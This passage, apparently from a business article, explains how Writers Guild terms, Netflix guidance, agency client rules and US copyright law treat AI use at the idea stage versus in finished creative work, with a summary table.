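The WGA tells writers to refuse AI transcription when they pitch an idea, because it regards the transcript as free written work (*Artificial Intelligence*, updated November 13, 2026). A manager who runs an automatic note-taker in every video call should turn it off for a writer's pitch.

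These terms cover pay and credit, and don't reserve ideation or any other stage for people. A studio can still have AI invent the story, and a writer who has permission can use AI throughout. Starting with an AI draft doesn't reduce the writer's minimum fee, so the studio has one less reason to do it, but it might still do so because it likes the draft or wants to move faster.

### Human authorship and US copyright

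The same agreement lets a studio refuse a writer's use of AI if it could weaken the copyright in a script. US copyright protects only what a human created. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose applicant, Stephen Thaler, had listed a machine as its sole author.

Copyright is harder to decide when a person and an AI both contribute to a work. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the tools then generally available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of the output. People can still hold copyright in words they wrote themselves, in their creative changes to AI material, and in an original selection or arrangement of it. When a firm registers a work, it has to identify any AI-generated part that is more than trivial and exclude it from its claim.

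A firm that publishes an AI-written brochure unchanged may have no copyright to stop a rival from copying it. If ownership matters, a manager should have people write or substantially revise the text, and keep the drafts to show who did what. Keeping drafts may not be worth the effort for a banner that will run for a week.

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. When a person plans a piece and AI writes it, the person's written outline can be protected, but the AI's sentences may not be, except where the person's own expression is still recognizable in them. The law therefore gives firms more reason to keep people writing and revising than to keep them thinking up concepts, whether or not readers prefer the result.

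### Where the rules leave room for AI

| Rule | AI at the idea stage | AI in the finished work | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some agency clients in 2024 | Accepted | Refused | Reputation |
| Netflix's guidance | Usually fine after telling Netflix | Needs written approval | Law and reputation |
| Writers Guild terms | Allowed, with no saving on the writer's minimum fee | Allowed if the writer agrees and the company consents | Pay and credit |
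| US copyright | No effect on the idea, which copyright doesn't protect | No protection for the parts AI made | Law |

Except for the union's terms, these rules all make it easier to use AI early in a project than late. A manager who simply follows them could end up having AI supply the concepts and people make the final version, which is roughly the opposite of human-led ideation.

That isn't necessarily bad for variety, because the story and hypothesis experiments suggest that a short AI idea does much less harm than a detailed AI plan. An agency could take either a three-word theme or a detailed storyboard from AI and still satisfy a client who bans AI deliverables, but the storyboard would probably reduce variety far more.
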